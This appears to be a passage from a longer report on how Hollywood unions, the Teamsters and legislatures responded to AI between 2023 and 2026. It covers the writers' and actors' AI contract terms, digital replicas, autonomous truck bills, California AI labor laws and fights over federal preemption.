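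The strikers' demands would have cost the companies little compared with a long shutdown. In August, WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023) estimated the total cost to eight large companies at about $330 million a year. Disney's share was 0.088 percent of its revenue. The union's percentages for Amazon and Apple are less meaningful, since most of those companies' revenue comes from outside film.

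In 2023 the studios were hardly using AI, so the unions' AI demands would have cost them almost nothing, but they still resisted. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* explains that studios have always been reluctant to agree to rules on a technology before they have some record of using it. This makes sense as bargaining, since a rule that is cheap today could become very expensive if AI improves. But the same uncertainty gave the unions a reason to insist on rules early.

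### The writers' strike

Before the strike, the union proposed a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts or as source material for them, and on using members' scripts to train AI. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology, according to a summary the WGA (2023) published as the talks broke down.

On 11 August, 102 days into the strike, the studios made a very different offer. According to the AMPTP (2023), they agreed that AI was not a writer, that an AI draft would not reduce a writer's pay or credit, that they would tell writers when material came from AI, and that they would not require writers to use it. The two sides kept exchanging AI proposals over the following week. On 24 August the union acknowledged progress but complained that the studios still refused to regulate the use of scripts to train AI.

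The strike ended on 27 September after 148 days. Coyle (2023) described it as one of the first major labor battles over generative AI at work. The signed contract contained nearly everything on AI that the studios had offered in August. It also provided for meetings at least twice a year about the studios' use of AI, if the union requested them, and preserved both sides' legal claims over AI training.

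So the strike probably won the writers most of their AI rules in its first hundred days, while the last six weeks did little to settle the dispute over training. The directors' union complicates this a little, because in June it had already won a statement that AI is not a person, without striking. But it was negotiating while the writers were on strike, and the studios had good reason to avoid a dispute with another union.

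### What a studio may still do with an AI script

*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the contract's AI article in full. Its main rules are:

- Text that AI produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for writing that can earn pay and credit. A studio may still generate as much text as it likes.
- A studio may give a writer an unpublished AI draft to work from, but it must disclose where the draft came from. The draft cannot reduce the writer's fee, credit or "separated rights", which are certain rights that the author of an original script keeps.
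- A studio cannot make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write. It can require other kinds of AI, such as a plagiarism detector. Writers who want to use AI need the studio's consent.
- Writers and the union may still argue that training AI on scripts infringes their rights. The studios did not agree to stop it.

Suppose a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires Writer A to rewrite it. The AI draft might save the studio time, but the studio must still pay A at least the minimum for an original screenplay, rather than the smaller fee for a rewrite. If it then hires Writer B to revise A's version, B gets the ordinary rewrite minimum. The AMPTP pointed out in August that a writer who reworks a script bought from a British writer outside the contract gets less protection than A does.

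The article does not expressly ban filming a script that no human wrote. Vice noted at the time that the deal regulated AI without prohibiting it. Studios have a separate reason for caution, because American copyright law protects only work with a human author. A studio that filmed a purely AI-written script might not be able to stop others from copying the script.

The contract also does little about writers who use AI to work faster. If the studio consents, the result counts as the writer's own literary material. Three writers with good software could then do the work of five without breaking any AI rule. Staffing rules might protect more jobs in that case. The 2026 contract requires more streaming and pay-television series to employ two writers during production besides the showrunner, the writer in charge.

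### Digital replicas and the actors' strike

Actors had a different worry, that studios could copy real performers rather than invent new ones. SAG-AFTRA wanted consent and pay whenever a studio made a digital replica (a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness) or used AI to change a performance substantially.

SAG-AFTRA said in *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) that the studios had asked to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use their likenesses forever without consent. It also accused the studios of wanting to create new scenes for principal actors without informed consent, and to train AI on performances without paying for them. The studios publicly denied the claim about background actors.

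The actors' strike lasted 118 days and ended in November 2023. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that under the union's new contract, a producer must normally give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning them. The producer must also get the actor's consent to a "reasonably specific description" of how it will use the replica, and the actor must sign or initial that part of their own contract separately. The producer cannot get blanket consent for future projects. Consent can remain valid after the actor dies, and if the actor never gave it, the producer must ask the estate or the union for it.

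A producer that uses a replica in the film for which it scanned the actor must estimate in good faith how many days the actor would have worked on those scenes. It owes the actor at least the daily minimum for each of those days, plus any residuals the actor would have earned in person. The replica therefore saves the producer little or nothing on the actor's wages.

There are exceptions. Actors may get nothing extra for a replica if their fee already covers more days than they work in person, or if they are highly paid and on certain flat fees. Producers can also make many ordinary post-production changes without asking.

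The contract requires producers to hire a set number of background actors before they can use replicas to fill out a crowd. Its rules on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that do not copy any particular real actor, were much weaker. A producer had to notify the union and bargain with it before using one, but the contract set no minimum payment.

### What the dissenters objected to

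Several well-known members thought the union had settled for too little. The actors Justine Bateman and Matthew Modine cited AI as a reason to vote against the contract, according to Fortune (2023). Modine, who had run for union president, called the contract's use of the word "consent" "purposefully vague" in a post quoted by Fox 11 Los Angeles' *SAG-AFTRA ratifies new contract with Hollywood studios*. Barnes also reported complaints that studios could still use synthetic performers, make a scan a condition of employment, and train AI on past performances.

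The union mostly accepted that description of the contract. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* confirmed that a producer could refuse to hire an actor who would not be scanned. The union replied that producers had done this before, often through fine print or by surprising actors on set, and that actors would now at least know in advance. It had never sought a total ban on AI. It doubted that labor law would let it demand one, and it could not bind companies it had no contract with.

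The critics had a good point about consent. An actor who refuses a scan may lose the part to someone who accepts, so a right that each actor can waive is weak protection for actors as a group. This is the collective action problem Olson described. The pay rules are stronger because no individual can undercut them. A producer who must pay the normal daily rate for a replica has much less reason to demand one, whatever the actor agrees to.

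The contract set no such minimum for synthetic performers. But as the union pointed out, if there had been no contract, the studios could have used them without even notifying anyone.

### Games, cartoons and commercials

Video game performers struck in July 2024 against companies including Activision, Disney and Electronic Arts. The Star's *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (2025) reports that the strike lasted 11 months and the negotiations almost three years, with AI as the deciding issue. The dispute took longer to settle than either Hollywood strike, probably in part because many games use non-union voice actors, so the union could not stop production across the industry as it had in film.

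Video game performers approved their new contract in July 2025 with 95.04 percent in favor, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. Employers must get consent for replicas and pay for the dialogue they generate, with about ten words counting as a line. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* adds that employers must report within 90 days of a game's release how they used replicas. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so companies cannot use their replicas to keep working.

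The terms exclude some AI used in games, such as conventional animation tools and routine sound processing. They require employers to say whether a replica will generate speech in real time, as a chatbot does. A game character using such a replica could produce unlimited new dialogue after the performer has finished recording.

A dispute over Darth Vader showed why one performer's consent may not help others. In May 2025 the game Fortnite introduced an AI version of Vader based on the voice of James Earl Jones, who had agreed before his death to the use of his archived recordings. SAG-AFTRA accepted that performers and their estates could license a voice. But other actors had been paid to imitate Vader in earlier games, and the union filed an unfair labor practice charge, saying the Fortnite company had replaced this work without notice or bargaining. The law firm Proskauer described the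 dispute as one about procedure rather than technology. According to Carcasole, in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*, Fortnite's maker, Epic Games, released a tool in April 2026, based on the same technology, that lets the game's users create their own AI characters.

The union won clearer language in other contracts. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) says the television animation contract recognizes only humans as "voice actors" and protects digital replicas even if they do not sound like the actor's natural voice, which is important in cartoons. A SAG-AFTRA summary says the 2025 commercials contract requires consent before anyone trains AI on a performer's data and removes the cost advantage of synthetic performers.

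### The Tilly tax

In 2025 an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood was widely publicized and angered many actors. Tilly was a synthetic performer, so no actor had to consent or be paid. In its 2026 negotiations with the studios, SAG-AFTRA sought a fee that would make using a synthetic performer cost as much as hiring a human. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that economic incentives had to "drive work for humans" (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*).

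The expected version would have required studios to pay an actor's normal fee into a compensation fund, much like the musicians' royalty fund of the 1940s. Two studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

The union instead got a test for when producers would use synthetics. Producers agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and stated that they did not intend to put a synthetic in a role a human could play unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film. The synthetic has to add that value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica. Crabtree-Ireland argues that replicas and synthetics have nearly the same capabilities. If that is right, the comparison with a replica is the strictest part of the rule, because producers need a real actor's consent to use a replica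 and must pay that actor.

A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain over it. If the producer breaks the rules, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that exceed what an actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month, which is inconvenient for a production that has already booked its stages and crew.

A made-up example shows how the test differs from the tax. Suppose an actor costs $20,000 and a synthetic costs $5,000. A Tilly tax of $20,000 would raise the cost of the synthetic to $25,000, so a producer would use it only for something the actor could not do as well. Under the test alone, suppose a producer who uses the synthetic expects a 50 percent chance of losing in arbitration. If damages equal the actor's fee, the expected cost is $5,000 plus half of $20,000, or $15,000, and the synthetic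 is still cheaper. Damages would have to exceed $30,000 to make the actor cheaper. The test can therefore discourage producers who simply want to save money only if larger damages are possible.

Nobody knows how large the damages would be, because the contract does not define "significant additional value" and leaves disputes to an arbitrator. The phrase refers to value to the film, which suggests that savings on wages should not count, but a producer could argue that those savings paid for better scenes elsewhere. Crabtree-Ireland thinks this uncertainty is a deterrent. It probably deters cautious studios, though a tax would have been harder to dispute.

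### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The actors' 2026 contract also closed several gaps in the 2023 rules on replicas. The table draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) and the union's explanations of the earlier contract.

| Issue | 2023 actors' contract | 2026 actors' contract |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Adds the "significant additional value" test, a bargaining schedule and possible damages above an actor's fee |
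| Replicas made from film footage, without a scan | No explicit rule | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Replicas the producer did not make for the job | Consent, but no minimum fee | At least the day rate, plus residuals where a human would get them |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Replicas during a strike | Earlier consent remains valid | No use if it needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
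| Reason for a scan | None required | The producer must have a business reason it can state, but need not volunteer it |
| Licensing performances to train AI | No express rule | Notice and a meeting with the union in some cases |

The rule on strikes protects the union's leverage in the next dispute. A studio with a library of replicas might try to replace striking actors, as Rupert Murdoch replaced his printers, and the contract now forbids the most obvious way to do so.

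The rule on training is much weaker. A studio must notify the union if it receives payment for licensing performances to an unaffiliated company that will train a commercial AI system for public use. The union can then ask to discuss the deal, including any money for actors, but it cannot veto the license. The wording does not cover a studio that trains its own model, and it also seems to leave out a license from Amazon's studio to Amazon's AI business, since the two are affiliated.

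The writers accepted a similar notice rule in April 2026, but their contract otherwise kept the 2023 AI terms. Their union's main concern was now its health fund, which had run short as medical costs rose and writers lost work. The union won a projected $280 million in new company contributions over the life of the contract.

Both new contracts last four years, until 2030, instead of the usual three. The studios had wanted five years with the writers, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. Four years is a long time to leave most of these rules fixed while AI is improving so quickly, though the bargaining over synthetic performers gives the actors' union some chance to respond before then.

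### Large majorities, falling turnout

Members approved all four contracts, but far fewer voted in 2026. The writers' percentages below use approximate membership figures.

| Contract | Voted yes | Turnout | Yes votes as a share of eligible members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | 99% | About 74% | About 73% |
| Actors, 2023 | 78% | 38% | 30% |
| Writers, 2026 | 90% | At most 43% | At most 39% |
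| Actors, 2026 | 91% | 19% | 18% |

Writers ratified their 2023 contract by 8,435 votes to 90, according to WGA's *2023 MBA Ratified* (2023). They ratified their 2026 contract by 4,282 to 456, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). Opposition among writers grew even though turnout fell. Among actors, votes against the contract fell from about 8 percent of eligible members in 2023 to less than 2 percent in 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports the actors' 2026 vote.

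A lower turnout is unsurprising when no strike depends on the result, and even the actors' 38 percent turnout in 2023 was higher than in earlier votes. The approval figures are still poor evidence of enthusiasm for the AI terms, because members had to vote on wages, pensions and health insurance in the same ballot.

### Did the rules change what studios do?

The writers' union has met individually with every major studio to discuss AI, as the 2023 contract allows. *Written By*, the union's magazine, reported before the 2026 contract that it had seen no evidence of studios using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on it. This may be because the rules were working, because AI scripts were not yet good enough, or because studios feared losing copyright protection. Studios that were experimenting privately would also have had little reason to tell the union.

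There is even less evidence about synthetic performers. The studios said in 2026 that their use of them was hypothetical, so arbitrators had no major studio case to test the new standard. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged after the 2023 deal that, even on replicas, it had no arbitration decision about the old contract clauses that claimed rights to an actor's "simulated likeness". The Fortnite charge was an important attempt at enforcement, but it concerned a game company's duty to bargain and did not test the Hollywood rules.

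Studios have used generative AI where these contracts restrict it less. Netflix said in July 2025 that it had used AI to create a building collapse in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* about ten times faster than it could have with ordinary visual effects. The writers' and actors' contracts do not cover visual effects artists. The contracts may have pushed AI toward less protected workers, but AI is also easier to use for effects than for a leading role or a finished script.

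Employment figures cannot settle the question either. The western branch of the writers' union counted 1,319 fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before, a fall of 42 percent. The drop was far too large and too early to blame on AI, given how little the studios seem to have used it for writing. The strikes had interrupted production, and streaming companies were ordering fewer shows after years of rapid expansion. The union blamed "industry contraction" for the loss of jobs in 2026.

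Production was also leaving Los Angeles. In 2025 California more than doubled its annual film tax credit, to $750 million, to compete with other states and countries. When a film moves to Britain or Hungary, American actors, drivers and carpenters lose work even if nobody on the production uses AI. A fall in writers or paid acting days per production would therefore be better evidence of displacement by AI than a fall in total employment, though studios also cut staff simply to save money.

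So far, the unions have shaped how studios may use AI and won some compensation, mainly pay for replicas. They did not block the technology, but the process for synthetic performers could cause some delay if studios start trying to use them. Crabtree-Ireland has called collective bargaining the fastest and most effective way to regulate AI. The writers moved the studios from an offer of annual meetings to enforceable rules in less than five months, which supports the claim about speed.

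These rules will be harder to maintain if AI can produce a good film with very few people. Writers and actors would then have as little bargaining power as the glass blowers did. A company outside the contracts could also compete with the studios by making cheap AI films. The actors' 2026 deal already leaves a gap for micro-dramas, short series filmed vertically for phones. The union can ask for talks if AMPTP companies begin making them on a larger scale, but if the talks fail, it can only publish recommendations for actors who negotiate their own terms.

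The companies that build the most capable AI models have not signed any of these contracts. The writers' union has supported lawsuits over AI training and urged the studios to act against what it calls theft of writers' work. But its 2026 contract lets it seek a share of the money when a studio licenses scripts for training. If writers start receiving these payments, they will have a small financial interest in AI companies continuing to license scripts, much as dockworkers gained one in container traffic.

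## Threatened occupations turn to legislatures, 2023 to 2026

The AI rules in Hollywood's contracts bind only the companies that signed them. A producer who never signed can offer an actor worse terms, which gives the signers a reason to demand weaker rules in the next negotiation. A statute binds every company, which is why the Nottinghamshire knitters had turned to Parliament.

A law can also cover workers who have no union contract. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and many truck drivers are self-employed. A group can win a law without a chokepoint, but it needs a majority of legislators and usually the signature of a governor or mayor, and opposing companies can lobby those officials too.

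### Performers

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, began getting protections from its contract written into law within a year of its 2023 strike. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two of its bills at the union's headquarters in September 2024. According to SAG-AFTRA, AB 2602 forbids contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work, unless the contract gives a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses and a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 requires the estate's consent for a replica of someone who has died, and removed earlier exemptions for film and television.

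The words "reasonably specific description" also appear in the union's 2023 contract with the studios. The big studios had therefore already accepted the main rule, and AB 2602 extended it to competitors that had not, which probably made the bill easier to pass. But unlike the contract, the law sets no minimum payment, so a non-union actor with a lawyer can still sell a replica cheaply.

Six months earlier, Tennessee had enacted the ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which added the voice, including a simulated voice, to the state's existing protections for a person's name and likeness. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract to them. People can also sue anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to make unauthorized copies of voices or likenesses. The film studios' trade association worried that the law would interfere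 with films about real people, but the legislature passed it unanimously.

Musicians had much stronger allies in seeking the ELVIS Act than in the recording ban of 1942. Voice cloning takes income from record companies as well as singers, so this time employers and workers wanted the same law. The Act is unusual among laws that protect an occupation because its clause on software applies to suppliers of the technology. It still does little to restrain general-purpose AI models, because cloning voices is not their primary purpose.

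California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed updates to the state's civil and criminal laws on likeness, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that another new law requires companies to label AI-generated performers.

### Truck drivers lose two bills and gain two years

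In 2023 the Teamsters union, which represents many American truck drivers, sponsored AB 316, a bill that would have required a human safety driver in heavy autonomous trucks in California for at least five years. The Assembly passed it by 69 votes to 4 and the Senate by 36 to 2, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Lorena Gonzalez, the head of the state's labor federation, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs, KQED reported.

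The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) lists driverless technology companies, Silicon Valley lobbyists and chambers of commerce among the bill's opponents. The autonomous-vehicle companies and their allies had spent at least $250,000 on lobbying and taken two of Newsom's senior aides to dinner, according to 404 Media's *Lobbyists Push Self-Driving Trucks Law Through California, No Safety Operators Required*. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying existing regulation was sufficient. Both chambers had passed it with well over the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

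The union tried again with AB 2286, which would also have required the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to report on the technology's safety and its effect on jobs. Newsom vetoed that too. In his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he pointed out that 35 jurisdictions already allowed companies to test heavy autonomous trucks and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He also said his office had offered several rounds of amendments, which the bill's supporters had not accepted.

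Even after the vetoes, the DMV's own rules kept driverless trucks off the road until April 2026. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, attributes the long ban partly to union objections about jobs. The Teamsters therefore got two and a half more years without driverless trucks after their first defeat, although some of that time went into writing the new rules. Manufacturers must now test with a safety driver before they test without one, according to NEFI's *Teamsters Sue To Clock California Autonomous Vehicles Rules For Heavy Duty Trucks* (2026).

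Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* reported that the union had wanted the legislature to decide the matter. The union had good reason, since it had won there twice.

### The lawsuit over the missing study

In August 2026 the union sued to have the new rules repealed. Teamsters California (2026) says the DMV used a shortened procedure meant for regulations with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in their first year. This let the agency avoid a full economic study, and it claimed that the rules would not eliminate any jobs. Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, reports the union's estimate that around 400,000 jobs, including those of the self-employed, would eventually be lost.

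Neither number is enough to determine whether the DMV should have done the study. If a driver receives $70,000 a year in pay and benefits, and lost pay counts as a cost, the rules would reach the $50 million threshold once they eliminated about 700 jobs. That is far fewer than 400,000, but the jobs would have to be lost in the first year, when many companies would still be testing with someone in the cab. The union's argument may be stronger if the companies' investments and savings also count towards the threshold.

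R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit. It objects that the union wants the old ban back rather than the missing study, and that the union's talk of public safety disguises an argument about jobs. It notes that the early Teamsters, who drove horses, accepted motor trucks and retrained their members.

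The first objection is fair. The history is less helpful, because wagon drivers could learn to drive trucks, but driverless trucks don't need drivers. The early Teamsters were in much the same position as the printers who took over the Linotype, while today's drivers are closer to the glass blowers.

Elected officials may decide the issue before a court does. During his 2026 campaign for governor, Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the rules. The union cites a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle.

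### Would a human operator cost lives?

The companies mainly reply that too many people are killed and injured on the roads to justify keeping human drivers once the technology is safer. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, quotes Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, calling trucking "a very dangerous job". The industry also says driverless trucks would ease a shortage of drivers, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026).

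If autonomous trucks are safer than human-driven ones, requiring an operator in each could lead to more deaths by slowing their adoption. The operator does not obviously make the truck itself more dangerous. But a company that must pay someone to sit in the cab loses most of the saving in wages, so it buys fewer autonomous trucks, and more human drivers stay on the road. The East Coast dockworkers' rule of one operator per remote crane discourages automation in the same way.

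That depends on evidence the two sides dispute. The Teamsters say the companies have not fully disclosed their safety data. A requirement that lasted until the companies had shown their trucks to be safer would answer much of the companies' argument, and AB 316 at least had a time limit. But a union whose members would lose their jobs when the requirement expired would have a strong reason to ask for an extension.

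### Robotaxis in Minneapolis

The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, also wants "safety operators" in robotaxis. The Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance, Workers Drive Minneapolis, that would have required a human monitor in the driver's seat. KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026) reports that it would have covered Waymo, Tesla's Cybercab and Amazon's Zoox. Rideshare drivers spoke in favor of the ordinance at a council meeting. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, saying it made no sense to require a driver in a driverless car.

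CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that on 15 October 2026 seven council members voted to override the mayor's veto and five voted against, leaving the override two votes short. The ordinance's backers plan another attempt, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

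In both places, elected representatives voted to keep a driver in the vehicle, and in each case the executive vetoed the measure. The earlier model, in which voters whose skills would lose value choose to stop the technology, fits the votes fairly well but not the vetoes. A governor or mayor answers for the economy of the whole state or city, and a company seeking a veto has to persuade only that one person.

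### No Robo Bosses

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, monitor workers, rate them or decide whom to discipline. It can make a job worse without eliminating it. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to tell workers about this software and to involve a human in decisions to discipline or fire them. Business groups opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools.

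A narrower version passed the next year, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 with several other labor bills. The list from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) includes these:

- SB 947 bans employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data.
- SB 951 requires employers to give more information about layoffs that AI causes, and the state to study AI's effect on hiring.
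- AB 1883 bans workplace tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems.
- AB 1979 keeps licensed health professionals, not AI, in charge of clinical decisions.

Merchant reports that legislators scaled some of the bills down to get them passed. Newsom also vetoed a bill to protect nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI, and another that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, said the new laws had passed despite millions of dollars of corporate lobbying. She called them an essential first step toward giving workers a say over AI.

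Most of these laws regulate how employers use AI but do not stop them from replacing people with it. Under SB 947, software can still recommend that a company fire someone, as long as a manager reviews the case and has other evidence. SB 951 requires a company that replaces its whole accounts department to explain the layoffs, but does not prevent them.

Newsom signed two much stricter bills earlier in September, and with them teachers won the kind of outright ban that truck drivers failed to get. According to the federation, SB 928 prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people.

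The state was the employer in these cases, or at least paid most of the bill, so no private company lost a business it had already invested in. Public schools also don't lose their pupils overnight to a cheaper rival. The ban costs little while AI cannot run a classroom on its own, much as Hollywood's AI rules cost the studios little in 2023. Teachers' power will face a better test if AI tutors become good enough to save a legislature a lot of money.

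A third law, AB 1609, protects customer service workers by requiring businesses to provide a human representative within 15 minutes of a customer's request. The Communications Workers of America sponsored it. Companies can still use chatbots for customers who do not ask for a person, so the number of jobs the law saves depends on how many customers ask.

### The vote of 99 to 1

Congress could override or forbid all these state laws by passing a federal law on the same matter, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI. The Senate's version tied a similar ban to federal money for broadband.

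Musicians in Tennessee had reason to object, since the ban threatened the ELVIS Act. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from the state, chaired a hearing on AI replicas that May at which the country singer Martina McBride testified. Blackburn said there that Tennessee needed its protections and that Congress should not impose a moratorium until it had passed a federal law to replace them.

At the end of June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, provided they did not unduly burden AI. She abandoned the deal a day later, saying the language could still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. She then proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted by 99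 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Cruz voted for it.

The 99 senators who voted against the moratorium included supporters who gave up once they expected to lose. The Democrats and the independents who vote with them had 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to be sure of a majority. Josh Hawley had publicly opposed the moratorium, and Susan Collins co-sponsored the amendment. Because so few Republican votes were needed, Blackburn's mattered a great deal.

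But many others were also pressing Republicans to vote against the ban. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the House version. Child safety groups, unions and populist conservatives who distrust large technology companies opposed it too. These groups could have won over other Republican senators even if Blackburn had kept to her deal.

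The compromise is the best evidence of the musicians' influence, because Cruz was willing to exempt their own law, the ELVIS Act, and others like it. If that had fully satisfied the musicians and Blackburn, the ban on other state AI laws might have survived. It failed partly because the exemption was too weak and partly because Blackburn had other concerns, especially children's safety.

Tennessee's musicians probably helped defeat the moratorium by giving a Republican senator a home-state law to defend, but they did not defeat it alone. A small occupation can have this effect when its state's senator holds a vote that both sides need. The moratorium's defeat protected every state's AI laws, including many unrelated to music. A better-drafted exemption could have split the musicians from the moratorium's other opponents.

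### Preemption returns in 2026

Later in 2025 Congress again declined to preempt state AI laws, and in December President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. The following spring the AFL-CIO and other organizations sent Congress a letter, which Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces. They wanted federal AI law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", setting minimum protections that states could add to. The signers included the unions of service workers, communications workers, food workers and teachers, and the Writers Guild of America West.

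In June a bipartisan group of House members led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not those on how people use or deploy the models. Obernolte said the group wanted comments before formally introducing the bill.

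This distinction would preserve most of what the unions had won. California could still require a human to review dismissals, and a city could still require an operator in a robotaxi. Writers and musicians would do worse, because the draft would override a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. These summaries can help writers find out whether a company used their work.

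The draft would replace state laws on the safety of the most powerful models with federal rules. It would require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The first critics in Roll Call's report were AI safety groups. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had signed the unions' letter.

A union that cared only about its members' jobs could reasonably accept this draft. Its exemption for deployment laws would protect organized labor in roughly the way Cruz's exemption was supposed to protect Tennessee's musicians. States could still restrict how AI is deployed, but would have much less power over how it is developed. The "floor, not a ceiling" position goes beyond protecting members' jobs, though the letter's main concern is still AI in the workplace.

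The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act was before Congress in November 2026. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry, calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the industry in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). It says the bill would take away some of the few powers that state, local and tribal authorities have over large technology companies, and would speed up data center construction in return for only token protection for electricity customers.

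Unions have less reason to unite on a bill like this one, which could weaken states' powers over AI while creating construction jobs. Some building trades unions already oppose moratoriums on data centers. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, but supporters of preemption can reintroduce the language in the next Congress.

### The Kelly bill

Senators can help displaced workers without restricting AI by offering them money. In September 2026 Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, was promoting a bill that would do this, the Make AI Work for Americans Act. His office collected endorsements that describe its main parts in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). A tax on the AI industry would pay for an AI Horizon Fund. The bill would also expand job training and national service jobs, and strengthen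 unemployment benefits.

O'Brien praised the bill for creating "pathways to protect workers and support them as their job evolves". A Teamsters local in Arizona liked the money for apprenticeships. The president of the American Federation of Teachers, the head of a food workers' local, and a former president of Microsoft also endorsed it.

Like the miners' and dockworkers' funds, the bill makes the people who profit from a technology pay those who lose from it. But the Teamsters do not have to give up anything to get the money, so it is not a buyout, and it is a better deal for a union than the West Coast dockworkers' agreement of 1960. O'Brien could praise the bill while his union sued to keep driverless trucks off California's roads.

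Unconditional payments could still weaken resistance. In the earlier example, a worker gained 30 cents from trying to block the machine. If a federal fund replaced a third of the worker's loss, the same effort would be worth 20 cents. Legislators who had created such a fund might also feel they had done enough for displaced workers.

Training money could strengthen unions if it went through their apprenticeship programs, because workers would then have a reason to join even if their old jobs disappeared. The effect would depend largely on who ran the programs.

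### What 33 parliaments talk about

Kelly's approach is unusual among national legislators. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied how politicians in 33 national parliaments talk about AI and work. They collected about 1.5 million speeches from January 2023 to April 2026, mostly from lower houses. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might be about AI. An AI model then identified 5,317 that linked AI to work, and classified each by whether the speaker treated AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response they wanted.

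The model's input did not include the speaker's party. Its relevance labels matched a human coder's on 98 percent of 538 speeches and on 86 percent of 190 deliberately difficult ones.

Politicians mostly wanted more AI:

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned | Typical proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Infrastructure, support for firms, AI in public services |
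| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Worker consultation, limits on surveillance, moratoriums, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, education |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours |

Regulation came up more than nine times as often as compensation. This fits the earlier idea that workers seek limits from a legislature but payment from an employer. A simpler explanation, which Chueri and Törnberg also suggest, is that people usually ask for compensation after a loss, and in early 2026 there were not yet large, settled groups who had lost their jobs to AI. If such groups form, compensation may become much more popular.

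The figure for regulation and restriction also overstates the demand for strict limits. When Chueri and Törnberg grouped these speeches by topic, nearly a quarter were about regulation compatible with innovation. The largest topic, at 36 percent, was copyright and protection for the creative industries and the media. Safeguards against losing jobs made up 27 percent, and algorithmic management and related topics 13 percent.

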